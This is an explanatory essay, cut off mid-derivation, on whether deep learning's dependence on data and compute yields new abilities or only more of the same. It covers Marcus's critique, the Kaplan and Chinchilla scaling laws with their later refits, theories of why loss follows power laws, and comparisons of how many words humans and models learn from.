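# Deep learning's need for data, and whether more data and computing power bring new kinds of ability or only more of the same

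## How deep learning uses data, and the argument that its progress is only quantitative

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, image generators and speech recognition. A deep learning program learns its task from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. It needs far more examples than a person does, and its results have improved largely as developers have supplied more data and computing power. Researchers have argued for over a decade about what this means. Some think the improvement is only a matter of degree and is bound to run out, while others think that enough data and computing power produce new kinds of ability.

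### Networks, parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a set of numbers that stand for the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, combines the results and passes them on, and the last layer's numbers are the answer. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. In an image network, the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The network learns these features during training, without anyone programming them.

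Training sets the network's parameters, which are the weights and a few other adjustable numbers. For each example, the network makes a guess, an algorithm called back-propagation works out how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error, and training adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, has 405 billion. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), though only 37 billion are active at a time.

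Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) on about 1.8 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models, a year later, on 15.6 trillion. By OpenAI's estimate, 15.6 trillion tokens is nearly 12 trillion words.

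Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For the largest Llama 3 model, this is 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), a law firm's digest of the Bengio survey.

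### Pretraining and loss

Nearly all of those tokens go into pretraining, the first and broadest stage. The model works through the text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. The token that actually comes next is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

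Developers measure pretraining by its loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Write p₁ for the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came, p₂ for the second, and so on through n tokens of text that the model did not see in training. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

For example, a model might assign probabilities of 90%, 60% and 9.5% to the three tokens of a short text, the third being a surprise. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.51 and 2.35, and their average, the loss, is 0.99. This equals the negative natural logarithm of the probabilities' geometric average, 37%, which is the cube root of their product. The ordinary average, 53%, would make the model look better, because a bad miss raises the loss much more than another safe guess lowers it. A model whose geometric average is 47% has a loss of about 0.76.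 A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible with real text.

Those two values come from OpenAI's own measurements, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model under the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model. If his logarithms are natural, as is usual, the probability on the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. He measured on OpenAI's internal code, so the values would differ on novels or news. Loss falls fairly smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, along curves that researchers call scaling laws. A rise from 37% to 47% sounds small, and much of the dispute is about what a gain of that size lets a model do.

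### Post-training

Post-training is everything done to the model after pretraining. Some of it trains the model further to imitate examples, using smaller and more carefully chosen sets. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from human judgements of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

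By one measure, reinforcement learning uses data far less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining the model is corrected on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before being marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. The interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel writes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that one common method has the model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. He adds that each skill requires at least hundreds of human experts to write sample solutions and marking schemes for the tasks.

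Bengio and colleagues find that until about the start of 2025, performance rose largely because developers made models bigger and used more data and compute in pretraining. Since then, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, so using more data and compute no longer means only a longer pretraining run.

### Marcus's complaint of 2018

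Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) is the classic statement of the complaint about data. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had sold an AI start-up to Uber, listed ten problems with the deep learning of the day. He conceded that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. But data are always finite, so a system must generalise from the examples it has had. Marcus thought deep learning was good at interpolation, which is generalising between known examples, but poor at extrapolation, which is generalising beyond them.

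Marcus illustrated deep learning's need for data with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition once can immediately work out whether a friend has a schmister. He argued that people can do this because they represent abstract relationships with something like the variables of algebra, so they can apply the definition to any sister, whatever her age. He said deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

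Marcus used video games to examine transfer, the use of a skill in a changed situation. DeepMind, an AI laboratory, had built a system that matched or beat people at many Atari games. A widely shared video credited it with realising that the best way to win Breakout, a brick-breaking game, is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a more efficient successor on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such systems had learned what to do in particular scenarios and had no concept of a wall. He found the same brittleness in reading. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a question-answering test, the average accuracy of sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

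The third claim, about abstraction, was the most fundamental, and Marcus supported it with his own experiment from 1997. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns the number it receives. The training numbers were written in binary and were all even. The networks handled these and some new even numbers, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. A person would see that the output matches the input and apply that rule to every number. Adding more units or layers to the networks did not help. Marcus regarded many of the other faults on his list, including the need for large amounts of data, as extensions of this one.

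He wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that work with explicit rules and variables. He also considered systems that learn without labels, for instance by predicting the next frame of a film, and expected that they would still need large amounts of data and still lack explicit variables. That expectation matters more now because language models pretrain by the same kind of prediction, on text.

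The paper came out five months before OpenAI's first GPT model, and its evidence concerns image classifiers, game players and the language networks of 2017. Marcus himself qualified nine of his ten headings with "thus far". At least one of his observations needs restating today, since OpenAI notes that GPT-3 could already pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. However, this learning happens when the model is used, and it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed for pretraining.

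MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) covered the paper favorably within days. Marcus has since applied the same criticism to scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them more. He told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly a human-like flexibility with unfamiliar problems. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he estimated that about half a trillion dollars had been bet on the opposite view. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he still held that pure language models would not reach AGI without symbolic methods, and added that the big companies had quietly begun to adopt such methods.

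### The argument in four premises

Marcus's paper contains most of the pieces of a larger argument that many critics share, though few of them set it out in full:

1. Deep learning needs vastly more data than people do.
2. Its gains have come from more data and compute, and not from new concepts.
3. More of the same inputs yields only more of the same ability.
4. The inputs cannot keep growing.

Therefore progress will stall short of human-like intelligence unless new ideas arrive.

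The first premise is Marcus's claim that deep learning is data hungry. Patel makes the same point about current models, which train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while he estimates that a person encounters about 200 million before adulthood. He also comes close to the second premise, writing that it is not clear that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He says the main source of improvement has been more and better data, with the compute to produce it. Marcus had similarly written of the 2012 boom that the idea of training many-layered networks was old, and that growth in data and computing power was part of what made it practical. The third premise generalises from the identity experiment, where a bigger network made the same mistake. The fourth extends Marcus's remark that data are never infinite to chips, electricity and money.

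These premises are independent, and people who agree on one often disagree on the next. Someone can accept (1) and reject (3) by holding that a network learns very slowly but, after training on a large part of everything ever written, may still gain skills that no smaller model had. Pachocki holds a similar view. He describes AI development as mostly one simple process, training a predictor on a very large corpus and then drawing out what it has latently learned, which is close to (2). But he also says that entirely new abilities have appeared as the loss fell, and that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss.

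One can also accept (1) and reject (2). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold every year. Methods could have improved that much while networks still needed far more examples than a child does. Premise (4) is about the world's stock of text and hardware, and its truth does not depend on how networks learn. Someone who accepts the first three premises but denies the fourth should expect models to keep improving for a long time without ever changing in kind.

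This reasoning combines two arguments. The first uses (2) and (4) to argue that if the gains came from the inputs and the inputs stop growing, the gains stop too. Premise (1) makes this problem worse, since a learner that needs more data exhausts the supply sooner. The second argument uses (3) and would hold even if data and chips were unlimited. It also assumes, though critics do not always say so, that human-like intelligence differs in kind from what the models already have. If the difference is only one of degree, "more of the same" would eventually be enough.

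The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because Patel still expects models to do a great deal of paid work even though they learn far less efficiently than people. A company has to train a model only once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions, whereas a human trainee who had to read every public code repository before writing a program would never earn back the cost of the training. The conclusion also includes an "unless", and according to Patel, AI companies plan to meet that condition by automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency.

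## Scaling laws: what more data and computing power buy

Researchers obtain scaling laws by fitting formulas to the losses of many training runs. These formulas are the best evidence that deep learning improves gradually, since a single curve can hold while the data or computing power grows a millionfold. Researchers can also use them to estimate how much more data or computing power each further improvement requires, an amount that rises steeply.

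### The first laws, and a dispute about how to spend compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the laws that made the idea famous. The team, from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When data and compute were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

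L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

This is a power law, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by some fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, whether the model grows from one million to two million parameters or from 500 million to a billion. Similar laws held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

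The design of the transformer hardly mattered. For a given number of parameters, a very wide network of 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. On kinds of text that the models had not trained on, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on the kinds they had trained on. This is about the best evidence there is for the view that the gains come from inputs and not from concepts, though it compares only variations on a single design.

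Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so they advised using most new compute to make models larger. A developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and MT-NLG had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

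Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Because Chinchilla was smaller, it also needed less compute to run.

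The difference matters for the supply of data because a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about 3.5 times as much text under the first rule and ten times as much under the second.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so any shorter run ended before the rate had come down, and its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that fit its length.

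Hoffmann's explanation, the learning-rate decay, turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan's team had put it at 0.73 after some adjustments (0.88 before them), and Hoffmann's at about 0.5. On one of their datasets, Porian and colleagues started at 0.84. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening period when the learning rate rises from near zero, lowered it to 0.60. Correcting the learning-rate decay lowered it only to 0.57, and tuning the training settings separately for each model size then lowered it to 0.50.

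*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explained most of the discrepancy more simply. Kaplan's team had left embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of its parameter count. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be half or more of a very small one's. When Pearce and Song applied Chinchilla's formula without embeddings to models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations differ on how much each error contributed, but both trace the discrepancy to the smallest models and support Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute.

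### The Chinchilla formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for having a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. Together these two are the reducible loss, the part that more resources can remove. For Chinchilla itself:

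L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. The perfect predictor would average about 18%. These figures can't be compared with Pachocki's 37% to 47% on OpenAI's code, because code is much easier to predict and because loss also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. Chinchilla needed about half as many bits per character for code as for ordinary web text.

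According to the formula, increasing only one input lowers the loss down to a limit. With 1.4 trillion tokens and an infinitely large network, the second term would vanish and the loss would stop at 1.85. With 70 billion parameters and unlimited text, it would stop at 1.77. To get below 1.77, a developer has to increase both network size and data.

The cost of that follows from the rule of thumb for training compute, C = 6ND, which gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a detailed count of operations and found it accurate to within about 10%. If a developer always divides compute between N and D in the best proportion, the reducible loss falls as C^−γ, where

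γ = αβ/(α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 ≈ 0.1535

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 91 times the compute (2^(1/0.1535)). With roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the largest Llama 3 model took to train, Chinchilla's reducible loss would drop from 0.25 to 0.12 and its total loss from 1.94 to 1.81. A second halving would lower the loss by only another 0.06 and need another 91 times the compute, or about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is some fifty times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025.

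Returns diminish because each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gain shrinks each time even though the proportional gain stays the same. Progress looks even slower in Kaplan's version, which has no floor E and a compute exponent of 0.050, so halving the whole loss would take 2^20 (about a million) times the compute. Pearce and Song attribute much of that difference to the missing floor and the same neglect of embeddings in small models.

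The formula also implies that a larger model can partly make up for a lack of data. A model of 405 billion parameters, nearly six times Chinchilla's size, would reach the same loss of 1.94 on about 670 billion tokens, less than half as many as Chinchilla used. So larger networks learn more from each token, as Kaplan's team had found. But even an infinitely large network would need about 320 billion tokens to reach that loss.

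### The constants were slightly wrong

Many people have used Hoffmann's five constants without checking them. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI estimated the constants again. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They then fitted the same equation to these runs and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

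They distrusted the original fit partly because it implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Its margins of error were also implausibly small. One exponent was reported as lying between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors has since confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program, which averaged errors instead of summing them and so stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text added to the error.

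The new constants put Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, close to the old estimate of 1.94. But they lower the estimate of reducible loss, the part that can still be removed, from 0.25 to 0.16. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute, down from 91 under the old constants. The table starts from Chinchilla and assumes that the reducible loss shrinks at the best possible rate.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, published constants | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit |
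|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The published constants predict a loss of 1.78 for a model trained with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, but according to the refit, no model could reach a loss that low at any scale. Researchers have only inferred E, the lowest possible loss, from how the curve bends at losses well above it. Even the refit's estimate has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss. Claims that language models are close to or far from the best possible prediction depend on E, so I would not put much weight on either.

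The refit supports the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. When compute is divided optimally between model size and data, α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty, since otherwise moving some compute from one to the other would lower the loss. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 for the first product and 0.046 for the second, which would mean the model was too large and had too little data. With the refit, both products are about 0.028.

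Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run its model billions of times also has to consider the cost of using it, and a smaller model costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore train some models far past the ratio. The largest Llama 3 model had about 39 tokens per parameter, nearly double Chinchilla's figure. This practice increases the demand for text beyond what the formula alone would suggest.

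### Why the curve might be a power law

The scaling laws describe how a network's loss falls with more data and computing power, but they don't explain why. An explanation would help us tell whether the network is gaining new kinds of ability or only more of the same, because we would know what it acquires as its loss falls. Overlapping groups of researchers at MIT have proposed two rather different explanations.

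Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A network either has a given piece or lacks it, and it learns the most useful pieces first. For example, it would learn to close quotation marks, which is useful on almost every page, before it learned the melting point of hafnium, which is almost never needed. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, with the k-th most common skill needed at a frequency proportional to 1/k^s.

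Thousands of jumps, each too small to see, would add up to a smooth curve. Once a network has learned the first n skills, its remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, and the sum of 1/k^s over every k above n shrinks roughly as 1/n^(s−1). If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss is a power law in N with exponent s − 1. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would mean that s is about 1.34.

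Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets they built from separate skills. There is no list of a real language model's skills, so they grouped a model's predictions by how each would change the network's parameters in training, and treated each group as a skill. The groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law with about the predicted exponent. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, which seems fair because it depends on the groups being real skills.

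The data exponent provides a further check. Suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. The amount of text needed to learn n skills then grows as n^s, and the data exponent should be (s − 1)/s, or about 0.25. This is near the published β of 0.28 but far from the refit's 0.37, so either the assumption about repetition or the model itself is too simple. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) questions the same step, pointing out that learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's frequency only under stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. It proposes a rival "Domino" model of the order in which networks learn skills.

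The other explanation starts from the fact that a language model has more tokens and concepts to represent than it has dimensions. It represents each one as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the network's width. A typical model has more than 50,000 tokens, plus any number of more abstract concepts, but at most a few thousand dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition, and the overlap causes errors.

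Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied neural scaling in a toy network that compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and is trained to restore the list. In one set of experiments, the network compressed 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions. Some features occurred often and others rarely. By adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls parameters towards zero, the researchers could control how many features the network represented.

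When the network kept only as many features as it had dimensions, it kept the most common ones and dropped the rest. Its loss was then the total frequency of the dropped features, the same sum as in the quantization model, and followed a power law only if the frequencies did. When the network kept every feature and the features overlapped, the loss was inversely proportional to the width, whether the frequencies fell off as a power law, exponentially or linearly.

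Geometry accounts for the second result. If ν directions share a space of m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more, which is close to √(1/m) when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 tokens in 4,000 dimensions this comes to about 0.015. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m. Twice the width gives about half the error.

The researchers then examined four families of real models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, all the tokens were represented, the overlaps shrank as 1/m, and the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 in width, close to the predicted 1. Chinchilla's data gave an exponent of 0.88. The theory is also roughly consistent with Chinchilla's formula if networks get deeper in proportion to their width. Parameters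 then grow as the cube of the width, so an exponent of 1 in width becomes one-third in parameters, and Hoffmann's team had measured 0.34.

This test is better than the one for quanta because it uses quantities anyone can read off a published model. But the toy network has no transformer layers and doesn't predict text, and it covers only the effect of size, not of data. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* has since combined this account with separate accounts of training and of depth, where additional layers reduce error mainly by averaging. The theory also stops applying once a network's width reaches the size of its vocabulary, because every token can then have its own direction and this part of the loss should disappear.

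Whether scale brings only more of the same depends partly on which of the two theories is right. If the quantization model is right, every improvement in loss consists of new skills, each rarer than the last, and it is misleading to describe a smooth curve as "more of the same". If superposition explains most of the curve, a larger model represents much the same things as a smaller one, with less interference. The theories are compatible, since Liu and colleagues assign the representation of tokens and the learning of skills mostly to different parts of the network, and both could contribute to the loss. I think that the evidence is better for superposition as the explanation of the exponent for size, and that nobody has yet shown what share of the loss either theory explains in a frontier model.

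### What a prediction of loss leaves open

In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Lilian Weng (2026), a former vice-president of safety research at OpenAI, describes scaling laws as a framework for relating compute, loss, model size and data. She sees their core purpose as deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. None of these quantities measures performance on a particular task. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, but we can't calculate from that figure how the model would score in chemistry or whether it can write a working program.

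Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every kind of text in a standard collection, and its average MMLU score was 7.6 percentage points higher. Yet it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic) and no better in two others. The average score was also higher than people had expected. A group of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% a year later, but Chinchilla had passed both by March 2022. An average loss that falls smoothly can also hide sudden changes. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average.

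The laws also depend on the method of training. Chinchilla's exponents come from experiments with one network design, one mixture of text and one way of training, so the equation cannot show that new ideas are unnecessary. Hoffmann and colleagues urged others to find approaches that would raise the exponents. The equation also does not cover training that repeats the same text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) notes that researchers calibrated the standard laws on plentiful data that the model reads only once.

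Even within those bounds, extrapolation is risky. A section of Weng's essay uses a toy simulation to show how tricky the fitting is in practice. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, a survey of published fits, reports that studies differ in the equation, training set-up and optimisation method they use, any of which can alter the result. The choice of runs matters too, because if every run in a study had 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data would always rise together, and no fit could reliably tell their effects apart.

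Poorly trained small models can make scale appear to reduce the loss more than it does. When Porian and colleagues improved their training settings, the loss fell significantly in small runs but only marginally in large ones. Without that tuning, small models perform worse than they should, and a line fitted to the results is too steep.

The line may not be quite straight. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their own results, and the first, middle and last thirds of their data gave different estimates of the best model size for the same computing budget. They suspected they were still overestimating how large models should be. At the scale that mattered most, they had only two comparable runs, Gopher and Chinchilla.

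## How much more data machines need than people

Scaling laws relate a network's loss to the amount of text it was trained on, but they don't predict how well a person would do with the same text. The critics' first premise is that deep learning needs vastly more data than people do. This is a claim about sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

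The term covers at least three quantities. The first is the amount of text needed to learn a language from nothing, which for a model means pretraining. The second is the amount of practice needed to add one skill, such as a new programming language, to a pretrained model or a person who has finished school. The third is the number of examples a trained model needs in its prompt, the text a user gives it, to do a new task. Current models do very badly at learning a language from nothing and rather well at learning from a prompt, so people who disagree about data hunger are often measuring different things.

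### Counting the words

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 210 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. A frontier model trained on 10 trillion tokens would use 50,000 times as much data as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion would use a million times as much.

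*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives an independent estimate from developmental psychology, extrapolated from samples of the speech around children. A child hears about 100,000 words a month in a home with little talk and about a million in a home with a great deal. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. The table compares these figures with those for two models, whose tokens are converted to words at OpenAI's rate of three-quarters of a word per token.

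| Learner | Words of language |
|---|---|
| Child of 5, little talk at home | 6 million |
| Child of 5, much talk at home | 60 million |
| Adult of 20, little talk and little reading | 30 million |
| Adult of 20, much talk and heavy reading | 400 million |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion |
| Largest Llama 3 model (2024) | 12 trillion |

Llama 3 had 30,000 times as many words as the heaviest reader in the table and 400,000 times as many as the adult from the quiet home. Patel's figure of 200 million is well within Frank's bounds, so the word counts for people are fairly reliable.

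The ratio is harder to interpret. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats such comparisons as accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because web text differs from the speech that adults address to children, and children also see, touch and interact. The ratio also reflects how much text developers chose to use, which may not be the amount a network needs to match a person. Llama 3 learned some law, chemistry and medicine and many programming languages from its 12 trillion words, and no 20-year-old knows all of that. Frank adds that psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while developers give models hard reasoning tests. He still expected a gap under fairer testing, because adults could pass most of the models' tests after reading far less.

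### Driving and robots

Patel also notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience count as training data, he writes, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives figures for a rough check. Florida requires learners to drive 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's system has covered over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

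At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 130,000 times as far as the learner. The ratio is much smaller if the learner's childhood counts too. Sixteen years of 16-hour days is about 93,000 hours, and 200 million miles at 30 miles an hour is 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as much. Patel's three to four orders of magnitude are plausible only if the simulated miles or Tesla's data are also included. Waymo's total also rises with every trip its customers take, so it measures how much the cars have driven, not how much driving the system needed in order to learn. All these comparisons show a gap, but they don't establish its size even to within a factor of a hundred.

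The robotics comparison doesn't give a ratio between the data machines need and the data people need. Patel writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid robot by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not enabled AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks. The operator's success shows that the hardware can do the work, which suggests that learning is the bottleneck. But the operator has spent a lifetime using hands and eyes, and nobody knows how many hours a robot would need to reach the same level, because none has done so. Human-level performance is still a forecast even for simple chores. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who refitted the Chinchilla formula, expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

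### Evolution and the senses

Some people object that the comparison leaves out evolution, which they see as the human brain's pretraining. It spent billions of years preparing the brain, while a network starts from random numbers. Patel replies that the genome is too small for that. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, because it has about 3 billion letters of four possible kinds, and at two bits per letter that makes about 0.75 gigabytes. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions (the targets that learning aims at), and that the brain's equivalent of parameters still forms during a person's life.

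The genome is too small to store a library of knowledge, but it could still give people a head start, because a short set of instructions can save a lot of learning. Frank lists evolved structure among his candidate explanations. Some psychologists hold that infants are born with core knowledge of objects, agents and events, and others that the brain's architecture steers infants quickly towards such knowledge. Neither would require terabytes of information. Accepting such a head start concedes much of the objection, but it hardly helps the case for the networks, which would then lack something that people have from birth.

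Patel's other reply is better. Developers still hire hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. If the trillions of pretraining tokens only gave a network what evolution gave people, it should then need little further teaching to learn new skills. Evolution also can't have done much to prepare people for such skills. Even writing is only about 5,000 years old, as *Reading Without a Reader* points out, and every child needs explicit teaching to learn it.

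Another objection is that a count of words leaves out everything else children see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that sensory experience would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The conversion is very rough, but frontier models would still have about 1,000 times as much. He also points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

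These cases show that no single sense is essential, but they can't show that the senses together contribute nothing, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks with people who answer. These conversations may matter a good deal. Frank's remaining candidate explanation is that children's language is social, since much of it comes in conversations that the child takes part in and that adults simplify.

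### Would a brain-sized network learn as fast as a person?

Another objection is that the brain may learn more efficiently because it is larger. According to the scaling laws, larger models learn more from each token. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is a guess, the brain is 20 times larger.

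The Chinchilla formula lets us calculate how much data the extra parameters could save. At the best division of compute, its size penalty, A/N^α, and its data penalty, B/D^β, satisfy

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, so the reducible loss, which is the sum of the two, is

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the size penalty vanishes. A smaller amount of text, D′, can give the same loss as before, provided that its data penalty equals the whole of the old reducible loss:

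B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

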